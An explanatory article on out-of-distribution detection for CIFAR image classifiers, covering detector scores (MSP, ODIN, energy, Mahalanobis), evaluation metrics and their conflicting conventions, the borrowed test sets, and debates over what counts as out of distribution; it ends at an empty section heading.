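# Out-of-distribution test sets for CIFAR models: SVHN, LSUN, Places365 and Gaussian noise

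## How an out-of-distribution detection test works

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Out-of-distribution detection means identifying pictures unlike the data the classifier learned from, so that a person or another program can handle them instead. Images like the training data are called in-distribution (ID) and the others out-of-distribution (OOD), although researchers disagree about exactly which images belong in each group.

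Much of the research on out-of-distribution detection uses small classifiers trained on the CIFAR image datasets. To test a detector, researchers give such a classifier images from CIFAR and images from another source, then measure how well a score computed from the network separates the two sets. The other source is usually a dataset built for a different purpose, such as photographs of house numbers (SVHN) or of rooms and landscapes (LSUN and Places365), but sometimes it is random noise.

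### CIFAR and the forced choice

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and split but 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton selected the images for both datasets from a larger collection of web pictures called 80 Million Tiny Images, and labelled them.

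The classes within CIFAR-10 and within CIFAR-100 are mutually exclusive, and no class appears in both datasets. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class, so its pickups count as OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, even though few people would think they don't belong with the cars and trucks.

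A CIFAR-10 network has ten outputs, one per class, and predicts the class with the largest output. It has no output for "none of these", so it labels a photograph of a staircase as a ship, a cat or another of the ten classes. This design assumes that the training data cover every class that can appear later, which Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019) call the closed-world assumption in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

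Most work on OOD detection keeps the ordinary classifier and derives a score from it, because adding a reject class has worked less well. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) tested a reject class along with its main method, Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to be unconfident on a large auxiliary set of images outside its classes. Even with this extra training, networks with a reject class detected OOD images less well than ordinary classifiers did.

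### Turning a classifier into a detector

The raw outputs of the network are called logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for image $x$, and $K$ is the number of classes. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the first class gets 148.4/158.5, or 94%. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these values:

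$$\mathrm{MSP}(x)=\max_c\,p_c(x)$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline detector. The detector accepts images whose MSP is above a chosen threshold and flags the rest. Papers on nearly every later method report their gains over this baseline.

The MSP is a poor estimate of how likely the classifier is to be right. An image that fits no class should ideally score near the minimum of $1/K$, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the average MSP on photographs of scenes was 72% for the CIFAR-10 network and 56% for the CIFAR-100 network. Detection still works because it needs only a ranking, and CIFAR test images tend to score even higher. However, hard CIFAR images also get low scores, so a detector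 based on the MSP will confuse some of them with OOD images. This problem is worse for a CIFAR-100 network, which Hendrycks and Gimpel found to misclassify about 21% of its test images, compared with 5% for CIFAR-10.

Three later scores recur throughout the literature.

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a modified form of MSP. ODIN divides the logits by a constant called the temperature (as high as 1,000) and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the softmax score. The shift tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images.

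The energy score, introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, $\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. Strictly, this is the negative energy, so higher values mean "more ID", as with the MSP. Subtracting 4 from each of the toy logits above gives 1, −2 and −3. The MSP is still 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but the negative energy falls from 5.07 to 1.07. If OOD images produce smaller logits overall, the energy score therefore reflects a difference that the MSP misses. In an example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 picture and an SVHN digit have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

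The Mahalanobis score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, ignores the class probabilities and works on the network's internal features, the numbers that its hidden layers compute from an image. It models the features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest one:

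$$M(x)=\max_c\;-(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

where $h(x)$ is the feature vector, $\mu_c$ the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix that all classes share. The matrix rescales the distance, so that a deviation counts for more in directions where the training images vary little. The full method also shifts the pixels, much as ODIN does, and combines the scores from several layers.

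### AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR

Whichever score researchers use, the test produces one list of numbers for the CIFAR images and another for the OOD images, and they need to measure how well the two lists separate. Suppose five CIFAR images get MSPs of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD images get 0.96, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55.

The AUROC is the probability that a random ID image gets a higher score than a random OOD image. The example has 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. The scores 0.99 and 0.97 each beat all four OOD scores, 0.95 and 0.90 each beat three, and 0.60 beats only 0.55. ID therefore wins 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 15 pairs out of 20, an AUROC of 75%. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves,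 and the area under it equals the probability just described.)

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but running a detector requires choosing one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. Five ID images can't be split at 95%, so this example uses 80%. A threshold of 0.90 accepts four of the five ID images and one of the four OOD images, the one that scored 0.96. Accepting the fifth ID image as well requires lowering the threshold to 0.60, which lets in three of the four OOD images. That one ID image triples the false positive rate from 25% to 75%, which shows how strongly this kind of metric depends on the lowest-scoring ID images.

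AUROC and FPR95 can disagree about which detector is better. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network against SVHN, switching from the MSP to the energy score improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but lowered AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%. A detector with a high AUROC can also still accept many out-of-distribution images. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable and imprecise, on which an AUROC of 90% or more is "excellent". The MSP's AUROC on SVHN is in that range, yet at the FPR95 threshold the MSP accepts nearly half of the SVHN images.

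The AUPR, or area under the precision-recall curve, depends on which group is called "positive". Precision is the share of images declared positive that really are, and recall is the share of all positives found. The AUPR summarises precision as recall rises from 0 to 100%. In the example, with OOD as positive and images taken from the lowest score up, the first OOD image comes immediately (precision 1/1), the second after one ID image (2/3), and the remaining two at precisions of 3/4 and 4/7. The average of these precisions is 75%, which happens to match the AUROC here.

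Unlike AUROC and FPR95, the AUPR changes with the ratio of ID to OOD images. If each ID image appears four times, the mix has 20 ID images and four OOD images. The AUROC is still 75%, and any given threshold still accepts the same share of each group. The four precisions become 1/1, 2/6, 3/7 and 4/16, and their average falls to 50%, even though the detector is the same. The chance level also falls, because a random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positives, which is 44% in the first mix and 17% in the second.

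### Two conventions under the same names

Hendrycks and Gimpel counted ID images as the positive class, though they also reported the AUPR with OOD images as positive. Liang and colleagues (in the ODIN paper), Lee and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues followed them in counting ID images as positive. In the Outlier Exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues instead counted OOD images as positive and used one OOD test image for every five ID images.

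Switching which class is called positive leaves AUROC unchanged, because the pairs in which the ID image scores higher are the same either way, but it changes FPR95. The Outlier Exposure paper defines FPR95 as the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. In the toy example, where "at least 95%" has to mean "all", the first definition gives 75%, as above. The second gives 60%, because a threshold just above 0.96, which is needed to catch every OOD image, also flags the CIFAR images at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60.

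Published results show the same thing on a larger scale. Here are three measurements of one detector on one task, the MSP of a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the OOD test set:

| Source | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | AUPR, ID positive (%) | AUPR, OOD positive (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 28.8 (reversed definition) | 91.8 | – | 66.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 48.5 | 91.9 | 98.3 | – |
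| Lee and colleagues | 67.5 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 94.0 |

The first two rows come from the same family of networks (Wide ResNets) and have almost the same AUROC. Most of the 20-point gap in FPR95 between them probably comes from the difference in definition, although two separately trained networks will differ a little anyway. A reader who missed this difference would conclude that one group had a far better baseline. The third row uses the ordinary definition (the paper reports that 32.5% of OOD images were rejected, which leaves 67.5% accepted), so the definition doesn't explain the further 19 points. They most likely come from the different network, a 34-layer ResNet, and its training.

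The last column is the easier one to misread, because both figures take OOD as positive and so look comparable. SVHN's test set has 26,032 images and CIFAR-10's has 10,000. If Lee's group used both in full, 72% of the images were OOD, and a detector guessing at random would score about 72%. With one OOD image for every five in-distribution images, it would score 17%. On those baselines, the 66.9% is about 50 points above chance and the 94.0% only 22, although the two AUROCs are within two points of each other.

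Both definitions of FPR95 are defensible. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the practical value of catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms, and their version suits applications where missing an anomaly is the more serious mistake. But it requires a sample of the anomalies to set the threshold, so each OOD test set gets its own threshold. The ID-positive version needs only CIFAR images to set the threshold, which is closer to the situation of someone who has a classifier and does not know what inputs it will receive.

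The choice of which class to treat as positive seems to come more from habit than from argument. Papadopoulos and colleagues switched conventions halfway through their paper so that they could compare their method with both Outlier Exposure and the Mahalanobis detector. They say that methods that change training usually treat OOD as positive, while methods that leave the trained network alone usually treat ID as positive. Liu's group is an exception, since they treated ID as positive when comparing their own training method with Outlier Exposure.

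### The borrowed test sets

The metrics require a set of OOD images, and in 2016 there was no standard one for CIFAR. Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2017, used both realistic and artificial images. The realistic ones came from SUN, an existing scene-recognition dataset with 397 kinds of place, and were resized to fit the network. The artificial ones were Gaussian noise. For CIFAR-10, the MSP reached AUROCs of 95% on SUN and 97% on noise. For CIFAR-100, it reached 91% and 88%. They presented these tasks as a contribution alongside the MSP and hoped that other researchers would use them.

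Liang and colleagues kept the design and the Gaussian noise, but took their photographs from LSUN, iSUN (a selection of SUN images) and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). SVHN and Places365 were in regular use by the end of 2018. The design has changed little since. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still tests a CIFAR-100 classifier against SVHN, Places365, LSUN, iSUN and a set of texture photographs, and reports AUROC and FPR95.

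Reusing existing image collections takes little effort and gives everyone the same images. However, their makers designed them for other purposes, not to contain what CIFAR lacks. The images are also converted to CIFAR's format in different ways.

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of single digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Netzer, Wang and colleagues collected it in 2011 to train systems that read addresses for online maps, and described it in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. It has 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 easier extra digits. The images are already 32×32 pixels because the researchers widened the box around each digit to a square and resized the result.

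LSUN has about a million photographs for each of 10 scene categories and 20 object categories. Yu, Seff and colleagues built the dataset, described in *LSUN* (2015), because they thought existing training sets were too small for the networks of the time. OOD tests normally use only its 10,000 scene test images. Liang's group made two versions of these, one by cutting a random 32×32 patch out of each photograph and one by shrinking the whole photograph to that size.

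Zhou, Khosla and colleagues built Places365 to train networks that recognise scenes, and they describe it in *Places* (2016). Its standard version has 1,803,460 training photographs covering 365 kinds of place. The originals measure at least 200 pixels on each side, so they too need cropping or shrinking to fit a CIFAR network. Zhou's group give 50 validation images per class, while *Scene Recognition with Prototype-agnostic Scene Layout* (2019) gives 100, or 36,500 in all.

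The scene collections all draw on SUN. Places adopted SUN's list of scene categories, LSUN's ten scenes come from the same list, and iSUN is part of SUN. Zhou's group removed images that Places shared with SUN, so those two contain different photographs. But the kinds of place shown in the collections overlap heavily, so a detector that does well on one is more likely to do well on the others.

A program makes Gaussian noise images by drawing each colour value of each pixel independently from a bell curve. The images depict nothing and weren't originally made for another purpose. The program can make any number of them (10,000 in the ODIN tests) directly at 32×32, so they need no cropping or shrinking.

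## What counts as out of distribution

Most people would agree that a house number or a patch of random noise is out of distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but there is less agreement about a blurred dog or a street with a car in it. Researchers use at least three definitions, and whether such images count depends on which definition is used, so the same detector can be good by one definition and poor by another.

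### Three definitions

Liang and colleagues define OOD by where an image comes from. In the problem statement of the ODIN paper, Liang and colleagues assume two distinct probability distributions over images, $P_X$ and $Q_X$. The training images come from $P_X$. For each test image, a hidden variable $Z$ determines the source:

$$X\mid Z=0\;\sim\;P_X,\qquad X\mid Z=1\;\sim\;Q_X$$

The detector receives the image without $Z$ and must determine which source it came from. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as OOD whenever the joint distribution of images and labels differs from that of the training data.

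This *source definition* describes collections of images, so it may not settle whether a single image is OOD. Suppose $Q_X$ were CIFAR photographs made 1% brighter. It would differ from the original distribution, but nobody could reliably tell which of the two a given photograph came from. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which accompanies a benchmark for detectors, uses a stricter definition that requires OOD images to have almost no probability density under the training distribution. But nobody knows the true density of CIFAR photographs, so in practice experimenters go by which dataset an image belongs to.

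The *class definition* looks at what the image shows. An image is OOD if it contains none of the trained classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, write this in terms of two kinds of change. If $Y_{tr}$ is the set of training classes and $Y_{te}$ the set of test classes, then

$$\text{semantic shift:}\quad Y_{tr}\cap Y_{te}=\emptyset$$

$$\text{covariate shift:}\quad P_{tr}(x)\neq P_{te}(x),\quad P_{tr}(y\mid x)=P_{te}(y\mid x)$$

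Semantic shift introduces new kinds of object, while covariate shift changes how images look (through blur, lighting or drawing style, for example) but not their correct labels. Only semantic shift makes an image OOD under the class definition. Another survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), describes this as the mainstream view, but writes the condition as $P(Y)\neq P'(Y)$. Taken literally, that would also cover a test set with the same ten classes but a higher proportion of cats. *COOkeD* (2025) avoids this by requiring new classes, and it counts covariate-shifted images as ID because the classifier should be able to label them.

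The *error definition* depends on the particular model. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a network $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true label. They want a detector to flag everything outside this set, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. Two networks trained on the same CIFAR images make different mistakes, so they have different scopes. Yang and colleagues call the same goal failure detection, and count every image of a new class as a failure, since no available answer is correct.

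This way of thinking is common in safety engineering. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and redefines it by whether users can rely on the model's prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) also uses the term "out-of-model-scope", but for inputs that don't activate the internal features the network's output normally depends on. Under that definition, an input the network gets right by luck would be out of scope, although Guérin's group would count it as in scope.

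### Six hard cases

Here are the verdicts for six images shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Image | Source definition | Class definition | Error definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blurred CIFAR dog | OOD | ID | OOD only if misclassified |
| Dog from ImageNet | OOD | ID | OOD only if misclassified |
| Pickup truck from CIFAR-100 | OOD | OOD | OOD |
| Street scene with a car | OOD | ID if the car counts, OOD if only the scene does | OOD unless "automobile" is an acceptable answer and the network gives it |
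| House number | OOD | OOD | OOD |
| Noise image | OOD | OOD | OOD |

The source definition makes everything OOD, including the blurred dog, but CIFAR already contains some slightly blurry photographs, so someone has to decide how much blur makes a new distribution. Guérin and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with brightness. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images, the accuracy of a 34-layer ResNet fell from 93.7% at a factor of 1 to 80.4% at 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. A detector that rejected every image at a factor of 2 would throw away mostly correct answers, while one that accepted every image at a factor of 4 would let through mostly wrong ones. The source definition doesn't set a threshold between these two levels.

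The dog from ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, separates the definitions more clearly. It comes from another dataset, but "dog" is a correct answer and the network may well give it. Someone checking whether the input stream has changed would want the image flagged, but someone who wants dogs labelled would not.

The pickup truck is OOD under all three definitions. Since neither "automobile" nor "truck" covers pickups in CIFAR-10, even "truck" is formally an error, though it is a much more useful answer than "frog". Whether the street scene is OOD depends on what the label is supposed to describe. Scene datasets label the whole photograph as a street, while CIFAR labels the main object, which may be a car. Anyone who uses these collections as OOD test sets has to decide how to treat such images, though the researchers who built them did not.

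For the noise image, $\Omega(x)$ has no value at all. Calling every prediction wrong is a convention, although a sensible one.

Standard tests and the error definition also disagree on a seventh case, an ordinary CIFAR dog that the network calls a cat. Standard tests treat it as ID because of its source and class, while the error definition says it should be flagged. To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known dataset labels to reject every OOD image and accept every ID one. They tested it on 27 OOD datasets and two network designs, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the training data. When the OOD images came from new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors.

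That figure depends on the mix of images as well as the detector. A CIFAR-10 network with a 5% error rate makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 test images. Adding 10,000 SVHN images brings the total to 10,500 errors, of which a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000, or 95%. With only 1,000 SVHN images, it catches 1,000 out of 1,500, or 67%. For a CIFAR-100 network with a 21% error rate, the shares are 83% and 32%. If unfamiliar inputs are rare in use, most errors will be on familiar ones, and a detector's perfect performance on SVHN will do little to catch them.

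### From two datasets to unfamiliar inputs in general

Papers usually test a detector on a few datasets and draw a conclusion about unfamiliar inputs. Written out, the inference from one dataset, B, goes like this:

1. The detector gives CIFAR test images higher scores than images from B.
2. The scores differ because B shows unfamiliar things, and not because of some other difference between the datasets.
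3. A detector that works on the unfamiliar things in B will work on other unfamiliar things.
4. The CIFAR test images are a fair sample of the inputs that the detector should accept.
5. Therefore the detector recognises unfamiliar inputs and accepts familiar ones.

AUROC measures the first claim. The next three are assumptions, and an AUROC of 99% is not by itself evidence for any of them. SVHN and CIFAR differ in framing, colour, sharpness and camera as well as in subject, and a score that responded to any one of these could separate the datasets. If it responded to sharpness, it would also flag the blurred dog and accept a sharp photograph of a giraffe.

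### Testing whether novelty causes the separation

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argue that the usual tests reward detectors for responding to the wrong differences. An object classifier should ignore a change of camera or compression method but flag a new object. They add that the task determines which changes matter. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is anomalous for a scene classifier, but a classifier that recognises beds should still recognise this one. Lower confidence because of the kitchen would be a bias that an OOD benchmark might reward.

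They instead propose holding out one class of a dataset, training on the remaining classes, and testing whether the detector flags images from the held-out class. The familiar and unfamiliar images then come from the same collection process. On CIFAR-10, they held out each of the ten classes in turn, using a Wide ResNet, and measured average precision (the AUPR with the held-out class as positive). A random detector would score about 10%, because one test image in ten is unfamiliar.

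The MSP averaged 34.9% and ODIN 36.6%. Deer were the easiest held-out class for the MSP to detect, at 49.1%, and automobiles the hardest, at 14.1%, probably because the network could classify them as trucks. A simple model of pixel colours, which does well on most of the standard OOD test sets, scored 11.2%. So the held-out-class test removes the cues that model relies on, and the MSP still responds to more than colour.

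They also built harder tests from groups of related ImageNet classes, again holding out one class at a time:

| Group | Classes | Chance (%) | MSP (%) | ODIN (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 24.2 |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7 | 42.6 | 44.6 |

For spiders, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) performs less than five points above chance. These tests are closer to real uses, such as noticing a new species in wildlife photographs, than a test with house numbers is.

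Better classification doesn't guarantee better out-of-distribution detection. Randomly masking part of each training image raised average CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.0% to 96.3%, but slightly lowered the MSP's average precision, to 34.4%. Training the network to recognise rotations as well as objects raised both, to 96.8% and 40.2%. Ahmed and Courville think the rotation task makes the network learn more about the shape of whole objects. The masking result is weak evidence because the drop is within the variation between training runs, but it does show that accuracy can rise without average precision rising too.

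Holding out a class also makes the unfamiliar images closer in subject to the familiar ones. For example, a deer resembles a horse more than a house number does. The low scores could therefore come from this greater similarity or from the loss of dataset differences, and this experiment can't separate the two.

Yang and colleagues worked on this problem with larger photographs. Their ID data was ImageNet-1K, and they looked for unfamiliar classes in ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes came. They excluded broader and narrower versions of the training classes, because a broad class like "frozen dessert" includes the training class "ice cream". They also excluded all organisms, because the category tree handles them inconsistently (it doesn't place cattle under "herbivore"). Then they spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could tell apart from the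 training classes by eye, and six hours on a final check. Their dataset, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

The construction exposed a difficulty in defining classes. A network trained on dogs and vehicles might have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat could be either a new class or an unusual-looking member of "animal". Yang's group avoided such cases by working out the broadest boundary that each ImageNet class could represent. CIFAR-10 has the same ambiguity, since its classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle.

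One study tested nine detectors on 13 networks and compared ImageNet-OOD with OpenImage-O, an OOD dataset whose images come from outside ImageNet. ViM combines internal features with logits, and ASH-B modifies the features before computing a score. These are average AUROCs for some of the detectors.

| Detector | OpenImage-O (%) | ImageNet-OOD (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
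| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 |

ASH-B beats the MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors beats the MSP by as much as one point. Much of the apparent progress in recognising new classes seems to have been progress in recognising images from another source.

To address the objection about similarity, they matched images by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image. A separate network, trained without labels on other photographs, measured this distance. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct (which clips unusually large feature values) detected ImageNet-R more easily than ImageNet-OOD, even though ImageNet-R consists of artistic and other renditions of familiar classes. The result depends on how well the separate network measures similarity, but it is the most direct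 evidence that these detectors respond more to changes in appearance than to new classes.

They also ran detectors on five ResNets with random weights. These networks had not learned to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so the ideal AUROC is 50%. The detectors scored about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred images more often than ordinary ones and noisy images less often. Part of the response to blur and noise therefore comes from the structure of the network and the score rather than from training.

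### Testing whether CIFAR represents acceptable inputs

Standard tests penalise a detector for rejecting CIFAR images, but not for rejecting familiar objects from other datasets. Yang and colleagues penalised both by using altered versions of the ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and ImageNet-OOD as out-of-distribution data. When the in-distribution images were sketches of familiar objects, AUROC was 46.4% for MSP, 39.9% for the energy score and 31.8% for ViM. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually rates a sketch of a known object as more likely to be out of distribution than a photograph of an unknown one.

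Even a change in framing can have this effect. In one example, a network correctly labelled a photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and several detectors scored the photograph higher than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the network still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, but the photograph's ViM score was higher than only 61.6% of the ImageNet-OOD images' scores, and its energy score was higher than 83.7%. One photograph can't establish how often this happens, though this result is consistent with the averages.

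Whether such behaviour is a fault depends on the definition. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, argue that a deployed system should detect many kinds of change, including changes that leave the class the same. Classifying the changed input correctly would be better, but raising a warning may be easier. Flagging a badly blurred dog is therefore a success under their approach, but a false alarm under the class definition used in *COOkeD*.

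### Testing whether success carries over

Guille-Escuret and colleagues built a benchmark called BROAD, with 12 datasets covering five kinds of change from ImageNet: new classes, adversarial perturbations (small pixel changes designed to cause errors), computer-generated images, corruptions such as blur and snow, and photographs containing two or more trained classes. They tested detectors that had no examples of these changes to learn from. These are some AUROCs with a Vision Transformer, a network design that processes an image as a sequence of patches:

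| Detector | New classes (%) | Adversarial (%) | Generated (%) | Corrupted (%) | Several classes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 |
| Energy | 95.5 | 59.7 | 65.9 | 83.8 | 71.3 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 |

The Mahalanobis detector is the best of these on three kinds of change, but it rates images containing several classes as more normal than ordinary images. A reader who compared the detectors only on new classes would choose the energy score, which barely detects adversarial images. The order also depends on the network. With a 50-layer ResNet, the energy score scored 91.1% on corruptions but only 73.8% on new classes.

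The images with several classes don't clearly fit the definitions. A photograph of a dog beside a cat contains only trained classes, so it is ID by class, but a network that must give one label can't describe it correctly. To check that detectors weren't just responding to a new source of photographs, Guille-Escuret's group made a matching set from the same source with only one trained class per image. Detection on this set was close to chance.

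In BROAD, a combination of eight existing scores averaged 84.4% over the five kinds of change, compared with 77.6% for the best single detector, so the results don't rule out broad detection. However, all five kinds were chosen in advance, and the combination might not do as well on a sixth.

### The "wrong questions" argument

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that there is a more basic problem than the choice of test sets. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes, but training doesn't require it to learn the features that separate those classes from everything else. A detector based on feature distance therefore measures whether an image is unusual in the features this classifier has learned, and a detector based on the softmax measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to give. Neither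 measures whether the image came from another distribution.

They demonstrated the problem with features by training a ResNet on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified these with 95% accuracy, and they then tested it on dogs. Nothing in its training had required it to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing.

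Uncertainty can fail to identify out-of-distribution inputs. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks confidently classified many dogs as trucks. Its confidence was nearly the same on dogs as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. In-distribution images can also be mistaken for out-of-distribution ones. ImageNet photographs showing several objects have uncertain labels although they belong to the training distribution, and detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

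Networks with two or three classes are extreme cases, so Li's group also looked at ImageNet classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to tell ID features from OOD features, giving it labelled examples of both, which a real detector wouldn't have. If even this "oracle" failed on some images, they took the remaining error as a limit on what any feature-based detector could do. With a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%. (Strictly, this is a limit on linear rules, and a more flexible rule might use the same features better.)

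In a second test, choosing the most useful directions in feature space for a given OOD dataset raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that were best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and wildlife photographs. This is direct evidence against the assumption that success on one OOD dataset carries over to others.

Training on examples of OOD images has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an "OOD" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network with Outlier Exposure, which improved detection on most OOD datasets, though not on handwritten digits. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on corrupted CIFAR images and on photographs of the same classes from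 other collections, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants the ImageNet dog labelled correctly.

### What defenders of current practice can reply

One reply is that a detector can be useful even if it measures something slightly different from what we want. The MSP reaches nearly 80% on ImageNet-OOD, where there is little covariate shift to exploit, and 35% on held-out CIFAR classes, where chance is 10%, so its score is correlated with novelty. A classifier with 1,000 classes also has to learn many more distinctions than one with three, and Li and colleagues agree that extensive pre-training generally helps. In their experiments, the MSP still accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD images at the FPR95 threshold with the largest pre-trained network, down from 77% with an ordinary ResNet-50. Some of the other gains from pre-training are less impressive than they look, because the models had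 already seen ImageNet-21K, the source of the "new" classes.

A defender can also choose the error definition. If the aim is to catch wrong answers, uncertainty about the label is close to the right thing to measure, and the two-class network's confident dogs are a failure of that network. Yang and colleagues' results support this choice for the MSP, but not for many of its successors. On ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit, a detector that uses the largest raw output, beat the MSP at finding new classes, 80.5% to 79.8%, but lost at finding errors, 84.1% to 86.9%. Its gain on new classes came from giving higher scores to misclassified ImageNet images, which helps when every ImageNet image counts as ID but hurts when the aim is to catch mistakes. It was no better than the MSP at giving new classes low scores.

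Guille-Escuret and colleagues found, by contrast, that detectors ranked in much the same order whether the aim was to detect changed images or errors. But their error test compared misclassified changed images with correctly classified normal ones. It left out misclassified normal images and correctly classified changed ones, the cases where the two aims conflict, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

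The most general reply is that no method can do what Li and colleagues ask without assuming something about the unfamiliar images. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image is OOD depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\mathrm{OOD})/p(x\mid\mathrm{ID})$, and the numerator is unknown. Their own one-dimensional example illustrates this, with ID values drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each value by its true ID density gives an AUROC of about 86%. Scoring it by a badly wrong density, centred far to the left, gives 92%, because larger values are then always rated more likely to be OOD. They use this to argue that a better model of the ID data can be a worse detector. But if the OOD values are centred on −2 instead, the true density still gives 86% and the wrong one gives 8%, so the wrong density did better in the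 first case only because the OOD values happened to lie to the right of the ID values.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that density models also have limits, and that an explicit "anything else" class works only if its examples resemble the inputs the model meets later. They recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but offer no general method for this. Ahmed and Courville concede that the standard datasets might serve as a very preliminary check on reliability. A detector that accepts house numbers as animals and vehicles has failed on unfamiliar inputs by all three definitions, whichever cue it was using.

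## Similarity to CIFAR, and the case of SVHN

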